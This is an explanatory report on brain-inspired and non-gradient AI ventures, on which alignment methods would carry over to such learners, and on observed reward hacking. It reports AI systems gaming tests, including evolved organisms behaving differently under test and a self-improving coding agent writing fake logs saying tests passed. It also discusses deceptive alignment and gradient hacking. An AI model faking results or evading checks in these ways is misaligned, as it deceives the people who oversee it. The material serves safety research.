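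Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, founded Numenta in 2005 with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm. They expected software modelled on the neocortex to lead to general machine intelligence. Private investors, including Hawkins, funded the work. Numenta released the code for its HTM system in 2013 and sold Grok, which used HTM to flag unusual behaviour in computer servers. In 2015 it licensed Grok to another firm.

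In 2023 Numenta launched a product that ran large language models more cheaply on ordinary processors, so its main business now served networks trained by backpropagation. Its cortical research continued as the Thousand Brains Project, which began inside the company in 2024 with a Gates Foundation grant of about $2.7 million over two years and became an independent non-profit in 2025. The project has Monty and the published experiments on household objects, but no product to sell. Donors can keep a non-profit running for years without customers, so the project's survival is little evidence for its method.

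George left to found Vicarious with Scott Phoenix in 2010. They too wanted to build general intelligence from principles of the brain, and they raised more than $100 million from investors including Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Samsung and the robot maker ABB. In 2017 Vicarious published its Recursive Cortical Network and Schema Networks. Schema Networks learned cause-and-effect rules from the game Breakout and could then play altered versions on which a deep reinforcement-learning system failed, such as one with a wall in the way.

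Vicarious's business was supplying robot arms that picked and packed goods. Customers paid for the service instead of buying the machines. In 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's industrial robotics company, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, probably less than investors had put in. George and some of the researchers went to DeepMind. Several of them later worked on Dedieu and colleagues' gradient-trained agent for the survival game Craftax-classic.

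### Geometric Intelligence, Uber AI Labs and Gamalon

Gary Marcus founded Geometric Intelligence in 2014 with Doug Bemis, the Bayesian methods specialist Zoubin Ghahramani, and Kenneth Stanley, who co-invented NEAT. They said their techniques could learn from far fewer examples than deep learning. The company never published a full account of those techniques, so outsiders could not test the claim. Uber bought it in December 2016 for an undisclosed price and made its staff of about 15 the core of Uber AI Labs. Marcus left within months.

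Besides the genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues, Uber's neuroevolution group produced Go-Explore, which kept an archive of promising situations in a game, returned to one of them and explored from there with random actions. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best. The exploration needed no neural network, but the group then trained one by gradient descent on the best runs so that it could cope with small random changes to the game. Uber AI Labs also created Pyro, the probabilistic-programming toolkit.

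Uber closed the laboratory in May 2020 as the pandemic cut demand for rides, a decision unrelated to the merits of evolutionary methods. Three of the group's leaders, Stanley, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, later worked at OpenAI. In 2022 Lehman, Stanley and others there published *Evolution through Large Models*, in which a language model proposes the mutations to a program. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve later used the same idea.

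Gamalon was the best-known start-up to bet on probabilistic programs. Ben Vigoda founded it in 2013, after selling a company that designed chips for probability calculations. It announced itself publicly in 2017 with $7.7 million in contracts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and about $4.5 million from investors. It raised another $20 million in 2018, in a round led by Intel Capital. Gamalon called its method Bayesian program synthesis and said it could learn from a few examples where deep learning needed thousands. Its first products turned messy text, such as product descriptions, into orderly database entries, and it later moved into chat software for marketing. It supported its claims mainly with demonstrations and had no open benchmark comparable to Omniglot or ARC.

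### VERSES AI

VERSES left the fullest record because, as a listed company, it had to publish its accounts. Gabriel René and Dan Mapes founded it around the "Spatial Web", a planned network linking people, machines and software agents. Its shares began trading in Canada in June 2022. Its main product, Genius, used active inference to make predictions and recommend decisions under uncertainty. VERSES presented this as an alternative to language models, which it described as relying on fixed rules and large amounts of historical data.

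The company did an unusual amount of publicity. In December 2023 it bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* inviting OpenAI to work with it. In January 2025 it announced that Genius had beaten DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, at the code-breaking game Mastermind. This was a weak test, because Donald Knuth had published a procedure in 1977 that always solves the standard game within five guesses.

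VERSES AI announced AXIOM on June 2, 2025. In the release, Friston called AXIOM a new paradigm for intelligent agents, and René said the company looked forward to building it into Genius. The company described AXIOM as 12 times cheaper to run than DreamerV3, but the costs it gave, 66 cents for AXIOM and $25.54 for DreamerV3, differ by a factor of 39.

The business behind these claims was small. The figures below, in millions of US dollars, come from VERSES AI's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* (2025) and its *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US securities regulator.

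| Period | Revenue | Research and development | Investor relations and marketing | Net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year to March 2024 | 1.97 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 52.1 |
| Year to March 2025 | 0.16 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 43.0 |
| Three months to December 2025 | 0.42 | 3.3 | 0.2 | 5.5 |

Revenue fell by 92% in the year to March 2025 because VERSES AI and the customer behind most of its earlier income had ended their contract. The previous year's loss included $9.9 million for a legal claim, which Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q4 2025 earnings summary* describes as an arbitration award. Marketing and investor relations share a column because VERSES reported them together, explaining that its efforts to promote the product and the shares were "intertwined and indistinguishable".

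VERSES depended on selling shares. Its share price rose from C$5.55 on the day of the AXIOM release to C$7.02 on June 19, which valued the company at C$184 million, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI 1:3 rollback* (2025). Four days later, VERSES merged every three shares into one. Between April and September 2025, it raised a net $13.2 million by selling new shares with warrants (rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price), and it spent the money almost as fast as it raised it.

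In November 2025, VERSES AI announced a financing with a headline value of C$14 million and, in the same release, job cuts (*Verses Announces Financing Agreement with a Notional Value of CAD$14 Million*, 2025). It received only C$700,000 at closing. The rest was due in eleven instalments of about C$1.2 million each, adjusted up or down according to how the share price compared with C$7.75. If the instalments were simply proportional to the share price, one paid at mid-January's price of C$1.45 would have been about C$226,000. VERSES also paid a fee for the deal in new securities priced at C$840,000, more than the cash it received at closing.

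In December 2025, VERSES AI borrowed C$2.65 million at 15% interest, secured by all its property. It ended the year with $67,954, about one day of spending at its fourth-quarter rate. It had total assets of $2.3 million and had recorded a $9.6 million provision for the legal claim alone. It had lost $154.5 million since its founding, and it acknowledged "substantial doubt" that it could stay in business.

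Revenue was growing from almost nothing and came to $818,632 in the nine months to December. One Genius customer accounted for $385,250 of the last quarter's $417,932. VERSES had first marketed Genius to data scientists, then turned to pension funds and other large investors, who would use it to compare ways of dividing their money among different kinds of asset. AXIOM had been tested on simple games, which are very different from that task.

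On January 16, 2026, VERSES cut its staff by about half, and some executives deferred their salaries, according to VERSES AI's *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market* (2026). René and Mapes resigned on February 8 for what VERSES AI (2026) called personal reasons. David Scott, a director who had once been interim marketing chief at Amazon Web Services, became interim chief executive and promised to turn the research into products for financial firms.

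Four months later, on June 18, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it would end its AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board cited limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of the product, and the time it would take to earn revenue. Scott said that the company had tried to raise money, merge, or sell assets but could not close a deal. The president and the chief technology officer resigned in a dispute with the board that included unpaid wages. Friston also resigned.

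Cboe Canada suspended trading in Verses AI's shares at the close on June 19 and began a 90-day review of the listing (Stockwatch, *Verses AI suspended by Cboe*, 2026). The last price was C$0.38, about 98% below the price a year earlier after adjusting for the share consolidation.

### Ndea and two newer laboratories

Ndea only partly fits this group, because its founders set out to combine deep learning with program synthesis rather than replace deep learning. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who wrote the widely used deep-learning toolkit Keras, left Google after ten years and then started Ndea with Mike Knoop. Ndea describes deep learning and program synthesis as equally important. Deep learning would guide the search for programs, to overcome the exponential growth in the computation that search requires. Ndea compares program synthesis in 2025 with deep learning around 2012,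 and says that most leading laboratories treat program synthesis as only a small part of what general AI needs.

Chollet has since sounded more radical. In April 2026 Ndea quoted him as saying that the company was building "an alternative to Deep Learning itself", using a method called symbolic descent. Judging by the name, the method may improve a program step by step as gradient descent improves weights, but Ndea does not appear to have published how it works. In February 2026 the company had advertised for someone with experience in deep learning and reinforcement learning to work on guiding its search, which fits the original hybrid plan better.

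The start-up investor Y Combinator lists Ndea in its winter 2026 batch, with a team of 15. No reliable figure for Ndea's total funding seems to be public. The company has released little by which to judge its method. On its podcast, *Abstract Synthesis*, researchers discuss their papers, including Kevin Ellis on DreamCoder. Céline Hocquette, who works at Ndea, discussed a method for learning programs by breaking examples into many small facts, but that paper dates from August 2024, before Ndea's launch. Between January and May 2026, Ndea used its X account mainly to promote the podcast and to recruit, and it announced no benchmark result or product there.

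Confluence Labs, another start-up backed by Y Combinator, uses language models to write programs that solve ARC puzzles. It reports a score of 97.9% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set at $11.77 per puzzle. It has released its code, so others can check the result, though the public set is the easiest to tune a method to. The method is a hybrid of the same general kind as AlphaEvolve.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and that their forgetting is "totally curable". The proposed cure builds on continual backpropagation, which trains a network as usual but regularly resets a few of its least useful units so that it can keep learning. Sutton wants to change how and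 when AI learns while still using gradients.

### What a company's failure can prove

Companies fail for many reasons, so a start-up's failure is only weak evidence against its method. Suppose, using invented figures, that a method is as likely to be sound as not, and that start-ups fail 80% of the time with a sound method and 95% of the time with an unsound one. A start-up's failure then lowers the probability that its method was sound only from 50% to 46%. If sound methods passed a controlled experiment 90% of the time and unsound ones 20%, a failed experiment would lower that probability from 50% to 11%. The experiment would still be much more informative under most plausible assumptions.

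VERSES is a good example. Its legal bill and the loss of its main customer both came before AXIOM, and neither bears on whether object-based Bayesian models learn quickly. The company's four-month search for a buyer, a partner or new investors is more relevant, because people who could have examined the technology closely did not complete a deal. The debts may have put them off, but their decision is still some evidence that the technology was not close to commercial use, as the board's own reasons also suggest.

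Researchers' choices are better evidence than the fate of their employers, because the researchers knew the methods well and had staked their reputations on them. Numenta's move into speeding up deep networks, and the work that the Vicarious and Uber groups did at DeepMind and OpenAI, suggest that many of them came to think gradient-trained networks were worth building on. But DeepMind and OpenAI also offered high salaries and far more computing power, which would attract researchers whatever they believed. Stanley, Clune and Lehman have kept their doubts and continued to publish criticism of how conventional networks organise what they learn. Others, such as Chollet, have moved in the opposite direction.

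Defenders of the alternatives can fairly say that nobody has tried them on a large budget. VERSES spent $27 million on research and development in the two years to March 2025, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Spending on that scale pays for larger models and for the years of small improvements in software, chips and technique that Bartunov and colleagues credit for part of backpropagation's lead.

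Funding doesn't fully explain the difference in results, though. Deep learning attracted its large investments after AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest with two consumer graphics cards. Vicarious had far more resources than that, and its CAPTCHA results were striking, but it did not follow them with a comparable win on a general benchmark. A company that wants to show its method deserves more money would do best to enter a contest it did not design, as Confluence Labs and the other ARC entrants have done.

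## Analysis: which alignment research depends on gradient descent

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, and to detect when they don't. Most of them study networks trained by gradient descent, so they too have bet on a learning method. If another method won, some of their work would carry over unchanged and some would have nothing left to study. Three questions help to tell which is which:

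- Does the research compute gradients? If so, it cannot run on a system that has no derivatives.
- Does it need continuous weights and activations (the values that pass between a network's units)? If so, it cannot run on a list of programs.
- Does its theory assume how gradient training behaves, for example that a system changes in many small steps? If so, its tools may still run on another kind of learner, but its predictions may be wrong.

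### Tracing behaviour to training data

*Influence functions* estimate how retraining without a particular example would change a model. For example, fitting y = w·x to the points (2, 6) and (1, 1) by minimizing the total squared error gives w = 2.6. At that weight, the squared error on (1, 1) has a gradient of 3.2, and the total squared error has a curvature of 10. Dividing the gradient by the curvature predicts that dropping the point would raise w by 0.32, to 2.92, while retraining without it gives 3.

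This method computes gradients, needs continuous weights, and assumes that training has settled near a minimum. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) takes gradient steps both towards and away from a text the model has written, then looks for the training examples whose loss changes most.

These methods are unreliable even on ordinary language models. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies found that influence estimates sometimes only weakly match the real effects of changing the training data. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that an example can score highly because it shares a feature with the query that is merely correlated with the property under study.

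*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cites work that adapts influence estimates to gradient-boosted decision trees, which are not neural networks. But each new tree is still fitted to the gradient of the loss. An example's influence is much easier to calculate for an exact Bayesian learner, because we can divide out the probability that each hypothesis gave to the example. In the earlier problem with three candidate weights, removing the point (3, 9) lowers the probability of w = 3 from 83% back to 57%.

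### Theories of what training produces

*Developmental interpretability* studies how capabilities form during training. Its questions include whether capabilities arrive in sudden transitions and what stages come before them (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Its mathematics comes from *singular learning theory*, which *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as a Bayesian approach in which the shape of the loss landscape governs those transitions.

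A central quantity is the *local learning coefficient*, which measures how fast the region of good weights shrinks as we require a lower loss. If the loss is w², requiring a loss 100 times lower makes the region 10 times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, it becomes only about three times narrower, and the coefficient is 1/4. A lower coefficient indicates a simpler solution. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) used the theory to predict that deep reinforcement learning would move from simple, poor policies to complex, good ones. In a small grid game, performance did improve in sudden steps, and the coefficient rose at each one.

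Singular learning theory describes Bayesian updating, so it fits an exact Bayesian learner with continuous weights better than it fits gradient descent. Applying it to real networks means assuming that noisy gradient descent behaves in a roughly Bayesian way. Researchers usually estimate the learning coefficient by taking noisy gradient steps around the trained weights. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) extends the theory to much larger models. Researchers would have to test the Bayesian assumption again for evolution strategies, which descend a smoothed loss. Discrete programs have no surrounding region of weights, so their length in bits would have to replace the coefficient.

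*Gradient hacking* is Evan Hubinger's name for a hypothetical failure in which a model deliberately influences its own updates to protect its goals. A model might arrange for its performance to collapse whenever its goal shifts slightly. Every small change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would not change it. This could also work against evolution strategies, which follow the same slope, but a genetic algorithm with large mutations might skip over the small changes that raise the loss. Even a system trained without small steps might behave well only while it is being scored.

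Theories of how traits spread in reinforcement learning depend less on gradients. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived an equation for the change in the average level of any trait, such as agreeing with the user, in one training step. Let s be an answer's score for the trait and ω the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability:

change in average trait = covariance of ω and s + average of (ω × change in s)

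Suppose half of a model's answers follow a user's hint (s = 1) and half don't (s = 0), and a step multiplies their probabilities by 1.2 and 0.8 respectively. The covariance between s and the multipliers is 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%. The equation's second term is zero because the step doesn't change whether a given answer follows the hint. George Price published the same equation for natural selection in 1970, and its derivation doesn't use gradients.

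Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion weights. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half the suggestions in training were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. The equation tracked this change closely.

The equation describes a change but doesn't predict which traits will spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, addresses this with a framework for measuring the separate training pressures on a trait. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model of *reward-seeking*, the trait of reasoning about how to satisfy whatever grades the system. In the model, more varied training favours reward-seeking if it gives an advantage on average and transfers between tasks at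 least as well as task-specific skills do. The rarer reward-seeking is at first, the more varied the training must be for it to become dominant. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* extends the concern from reward to other goals closely tied to being selected, which makes it easier to apply to evolution.

Forecasts would still need adjusting for a different learner. Under natural selection, the odds of a trait with a fixed advantage grow at the same rate whether the trait is rare or common. If one adjustable number sets the trait's probability p, plain gradient ascent on the average reward multiplies that rate by p × (1 − p). A trait found in 0.1% of answers would therefore initially spread about 1,000 times more slowly than in an evolving population with the same advantage and step size.

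### Reading activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a network's activations. *Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the activations to change the network's behaviour. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the activations as combinations of a few features, each of which ideally has a clear meaning. All three need continuous activations, but the weights can be set by any method. They should therefore run on a network evolved by a genetic algorithm, though the features they find might be organised differently.

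It is also unclear how much sparse autoencoders add on ordinary networks. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who reports that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of existing neurons. Cammarata's audit of one large language model suggested that about 90% of its neurons had one main function. If that holds up, interpretability may become easier, but researchers would need to repeat the audit on networks trained in other ways.

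### Shaping and testing behaviour

In training on human feedback, people compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce answers that the second network scores highly. This last step normally uses gradients but requires only the scores, so evolution strategies could replace the gradient-based method. If the model were a program rather than a neural network, the scores could rank candidate programs.

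The lessons are less certain to generalise in the same way. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on beneficial behaviour also improved models in areas the training did not cover, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This can happen because a network uses the same weights for different tasks. If a learner keeps a separate program for each task, correcting one program may leave the others unchanged.

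Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, model this kind of generalisation without gradient descent. A trainer prescribes actions in some situations, and the trainee's new bias is a compromise between the old bias and the training. Suppose the new bias is 60% of the old one plus 40% of the deviation in the training. If an employee who overspends by 10 practises spending exactly the right amount, a bias of 6 remains in other situations. Practising underspending by 15 would remove the bias, but the employee would then spend too little in the practised situations. The best training therefore overcorrects somewhat. Gao and Wolitzky apply the model to firms and families as well as to AI, but its results depend on which biases the trainee could have.

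Monitoring written reasoning means reading the steps a language model writes before it answers, to catch bad intentions early. It needs no gradients or access to weights, but it assumes that the model learned to reason in human language and that, after any further training, the written steps still reflect what determines its answer. The method can't be used on a learner that never uses language.

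Behavioural evaluation tests what a system does in chosen situations. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) trained a small language model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour, and it matched a much stronger model at the task. The auditor learned by gradient descent, but its target could be anything that holds a conversation. Some tests also need a target that absorbs beliefs from documents. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated a test that fine-tunes a model on invented documents about what its grader wants, then checks whose wishes the model follows. The original study found that deference to the grader increased with more reinforcement learning, but this did not happen with Olmo 3, an open model.

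Evaluation has limits even when the learning method stays the same. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that evaluations are now the group's second priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Like other forms of *scalable oversight*, it aims to help people supervise systems that know more than they do. Its rules don't depend on gradients, but the two systems must be able to argue in language, and at present they get that ability from gradient training.

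### Inferred goals, proofs and compute limits

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. The machine must infer the goal from what the person does, which gives it a reason to ask questions and, in many cases, to let the person switch it off. The theory comes from game theory and Bayesian inference, so it suits a Bayesian learner at least as well as it suits a neural network.

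*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a broader plan for "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. A proof holds regardless of how the system was produced. Engineers already know much more about proving properties of ordinary programs than of large neural networks.

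Some laws use training computation as a rough measure of danger. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The count doesn't depend on gradients, but what we know about how it relates to a model's abilities comes from gradient training. The relationship could be very different for other methods. SOMA, for example, used far more computation than backpropagation and still produced a worse model.

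The table below applies the three questions to each agenda. The non-gradient column assumes a learner made of programs. If the learner were an evolved neural network instead, tools that only read activations would still work. The hybrid column assumes that a gradient-trained language model proposes programs and a separate search selects them.

| Agenda | What it relies on | Estimated-gradient | Non-gradient | Hybrid |
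| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influence functions and gradient attribution | Gradients, continuous weights, training theory | Survives if the network is differentiable | Lapses | Survives for the network |
| Singular learning theory, developmental interpretability | Gradients in practice, continuous weights, training theory | Needs rebuilding | Needs rebuilding | Survives for the network |
| Gradient hacking | Training theory | Survives | Lapses in its strict form | Survives for the network |
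| Trait theories | Training theory, for forecasts only | Survives | Needs rebuilding | Needs rebuilding |
| Sparse autoencoders, probes, steering | Continuous activations | Survives | Lapses | Survives for the network |
| Training on human feedback | Gradients in practice | Survives | Needs rebuilding | Survives for the network |
| Monitoring written reasoning | Reasoning in human language | Survives | Lapses | Survives for the network |
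| Behavioural evaluation | Ability to run tests | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Debate and scalable oversight | Ability to argue | Survives | Needs rebuilding | Survives |
| Assistance games | None of the three | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Formal verification | A written specification | Survives, still hard for networks | Survives and gets easier | Survives for the programs |
| Compute thresholds | Link between compute and ability | Needs rebuilding | Lapses | Needs rebuilding |

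### A learner with a growing library of programs

Suppose a system like DreamCoder, but with no neural network, learns from accountants' past decisions which invoices a company should pay. One block it has added to its library, *known*, checks whether the company has paid a supplier before.

An auditor might want to know which training data produced *known*. Suppose the block takes 30 bits to store and shortens each of five solutions by 8 bits, for a net saving of 10 bits. Without one of those solutions, the saving is 2 bits and the learner still adds the block. Without two, the block would increase the total by 6 bits, so the learner leaves it out. Rerunning the library step gives an exact answer, but removing only one example at a time would suggest that none of them mattered.

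The library's history records how the system developed, so researchers don't need to detect hidden transitions in a loss landscape. Probes and steering don't apply, but an engineer can read *known*, list every program that uses it and edit it. This becomes hard when the library holds thousands of unnamed blocks. A log of each program's execution can replace written reasoning, and is more reliable because it consists of the steps that produced the decision.

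Gradient hacking in the strict sense is impossible here, but a program could still behave well on past invoices and then send money to the wrong account after a certain date. Under the usual prior, which halves a program's probability for each extra bit, a 20-bit date condition makes this program about a million times less probable than the same program without it. The condition doesn't improve the fit to past decisions, so the search would almost never choose it. A search that ignored program length would not have this protection.

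The trait equation needs a change too. Soubki and colleagues assume that any answer with nonzero probability after a training step also had nonzero probability before it. Language models satisfy this because they give every possible text some probability. A fixed program gives only one answer, so replacing it can introduce an answer that previously had zero probability. We can instead treat old programs as parents and new ones as offspring, as in biology, and use the equation's second term for the differences between them.

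Human feedback also works differently. One correction rules out every program inconsistent with it, but affects other decisions only if the programs that make them share the faulty code. In an assistance game, the learner would keep several hypotheses about what the company wants and ask about an invoice for which they give different answers. Behavioural tests work as usual, and testers can also read the code to find cases worth trying. The learner couldn't take part in a debate, though two language models could debate whether its code is safe.

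Formal verification gains the most. If engineers prove that the block *known* never changes the amount of a payment, the proof holds in every program that uses it. But no procedure can answer every such question for every possible program. A proof that the system pays only legitimate invoices would also need a formal definition of "legitimate".

Compute thresholds would miss DreamCoder. Its longest experiment took about a year of processor time. At ten billion operations a second, that is roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about one thirty-millionth of the European threshold.

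Most alignment research on neural networks applies again if the system uses one to guide its search. DreamCoder's network only decides which programs to try first, so the harm it can cause is limited. In a system like AlphaEvolve, a language model writes the code, and a misaligned model could submit a program that passes every test but contains a deliberate flaw. Reading the program might reveal the flaw, but finding out why the model put it there would require tools for studying neural networks.

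### Does the mesa-optimisation argument need gradient descent?

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead is an optimiser, but a bottle cap is not, although its designers optimised it to hold water in. Training is also a search, and when it finds a model that is itself an optimiser, they call that model a *mesa-optimiser*.

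The danger is that a model may learn a different objective from the one used to train it. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks red objects scores just as well in training as one that seeks doors, but the two would behave differently if a door were blue.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain why training might favour optimisers. Training has P bits of selection to spend, where each bit halves the remaining candidates. It can spend them on preparing responses to N different situations, or spend f(x) of them on building a model that does x bits of search in any situation it meets. Each situation then gets

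(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. Let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 20x. With 5 situations, prepared responses get 200 bits each and building in search only lowers the total. With 100 situations, prepared responses get 10 bits each, while a model that spends the whole budget on search gets 50.

This formula does not involve gradients. Hubinger and colleagues apply their argument to local search in general, including genetic algorithms, and use natural evolution as an analogy. They consider a mesa-optimiser more plausible if the learner searches for the shortest program that solves a task. For a long enough maze, a general path-finding program is shorter than a list of every turn, so a search for short programs might find the path-finder even if it were trained on only one maze. In 2016, Paul Christiano made a related argument about Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Some short programs might simulate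 worlds containing agents, and those agents might have reasons to manipulate the predictions.

The first argument against independence is that the kind of search affects the outcome. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a lookup table, which stores each answer separately, will never be an optimiser. A small domain-specific language without loops or planning can't express one either. Building in a planner, as AXIOM's designers did, reduces the benefit of learning one. Penalising running time also discourages learned optimisers. In Levin search, running 100,000 times longer counts against a program as much as about 17 extra bits of length, which could be enough for the search to favour a list of prepared answers over an optimiser.

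The argument about deception depends more on gradual training. A *deceptively aligned* system pursues the training objective only to avoid modification, until it can safely pursue its own. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The system's goal must extend across updates, it must understand that training is selecting it for something, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. They mostly assume that training modifies a system step by step, and largely set aside learners that build a new algorithm each time. A program that a search has just written from scratch has no earlier version whose goals it could protect.

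But Hubinger and colleagues also note that the threat may simply be that the search won't select the system, in which case the third condition is met once the system is selected. A program that plans ahead and has a long-term goal could work out that giving the expected answers will get it selected. The length penalty in the invoice example wouldn't rule this out, because a general planner needs no separate line of code specifying when to misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues also expect several wrong objectives to be simpler than the right one, so a preference for short programs could favour a wrong one.

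A powerful search over a rich enough space can therefore select a system that itself searches for the wrong thing, whether or not gradient descent is used. How likely this is depends on the space and on the penalties for length and running time. The concern that a system will gradually come to protect its goals from training applies only to learners that change step by step, including evolving populations and networks trained by gradient descent. These arguments are theoretical and don't provide probabilities.

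### Planning for a brain-like system

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022, revised through 2026), by Steven Byrnes of Astera, examines how to make an AI safe if it learns and reasons the way the brain does. Byrnes thinks people could build such a system long before they fully understood the brain, much as engineers can train an image network without understanding everything it learns.

The central problem is the reward function, which determines which outcomes count as good for the system. In Byrnes's view, the wrong reward function would produce a system indifferent to human welfare, and nobody knows what the right one is. People's innate drives, such as compassion and the urge to follow norms, may offer a model. According to *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes published a sketch of how the brain might implement such drives, and in 2025 began applying it to the technical alignment problem.

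This programme relies on a theory of learning, though it doesn't compute gradients or read activations. In *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, Byrnes argues that a brain-like system would differ from any known algorithm, but that the aspects that matter for safety would resemble actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. In this design, a model predicts what will happen, a critic estimates how good that would be, and an actor chooses what to do. The brain might implement this design with local learning rules or something close to backpropagation, so research on badly chosen rewards would still apply if the learning rule changed.

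Byrnes is more doubtful about interpretability. A summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* lists the scale of the systems, competitive pressure, and continual learning as obstacles to relying on it alone. A system that keeps learning can change after researchers examine it, so they would have to keep examining it. Continual learning is a stronger objection for a brain-like learner than for today's models, whose weights usually stay fixed while people use them.

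Byrnes does not regard changing the learning method as a safety measure. Byrnes's 2026 posts include *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* and one on how different training losses produce different kinds of misalignment in language models.

Those who expect current research to transfer can point to the trait equation, which holds for birds as well as language models, and to Gao and Wolitzky's model, which covers employees and children. They can also argue that making language models trustworthy would help even if none of the methods carried over, because people use these models now and the models may do much of the research on whatever replaces them.

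Tools that depend on the details of a network, such as influence functions and sparse autoencoders, are the least likely to transfer. General theories transfer better, partly because they specify less. The trait equation applies to any learner, but researchers still have to measure the covariance for each one. They could first test transfer on the networks that Such and colleagues evolved, which have continuous activations but were trained without gradients. If probes and trait forecasts developed on gradient-trained networks failed there, they would be unlikely to work on learners that differ more.

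## Observed behaviour: whether other kinds of learner are safer

Reward hacking is a familiar failure of gradient-trained systems. Researchers who evolve programs and robots encountered it decades before the first large language models, so there is a long record of how other learners behave when the measure of success is flawed.

### Creatures and programs that evolved to cheat

In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected 32 stories in which evolution inside a computer surprised the people running it. They think the most common surprise is a gap between what researchers mean to select for and what their score rewards. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims bred simulated creatures built from blocks and scored them on average speed over ten seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but selection favoured tall, rigid creatures that gained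 speed by falling over.

| Task | What the score measured | What evolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jump high | Height reached by the block that started lowest | A tall pole that kicked its foot upwards as it toppled |
| Repair a sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Learn which objects are poisonous | Correct choices about what to eat | Networks that ignored the objects and alternated, because food and poison always took turns |
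| Stop a landing aircraft gently | Low force on the plane and pilot | A force so large that the computer's number overflowed to zero |
| Play the Atari game Q*bert | Points | Play that triggered an unknown bug and scored nearly a million, against a previous best of about 24,000 |

In another experiment, one evolved program deleted the files that held the correct answers. The scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all the competing programs.

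The case closest to what alignment researchers fear involved digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system paused at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds still rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. After Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms did the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, so a fast organism could pass the test by luck. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking speeds along each family line and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors.

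The organisms behaved differently under test, as a deceptively aligned system would, but without planning to or knowing that they were being tested. Mutants whose response to the test inputs happened to hide their speed survived and spread. Selection can therefore produce behaviour that defeats a safety test without producing a mesa-optimiser.

Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so the collection doesn't show how often evolution exploits flaws in the score or simulator. In most cases the researchers fixed the score or simulator, but only after someone noticed the problem.

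### Evolved code written by language models

Newer systems have a language model write the mutations. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program. A language model with fixed weights makes the changes, a benchmark scores each new version, and an archive keeps the working versions so that later versions can branch from any of them. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20%.

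Instead of running a program's tests, the language model sometimes wrote a fake log showing that they had all passed. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's own account, adds that the agent later relied on the fake log and wrongly concluded that its changes worked.

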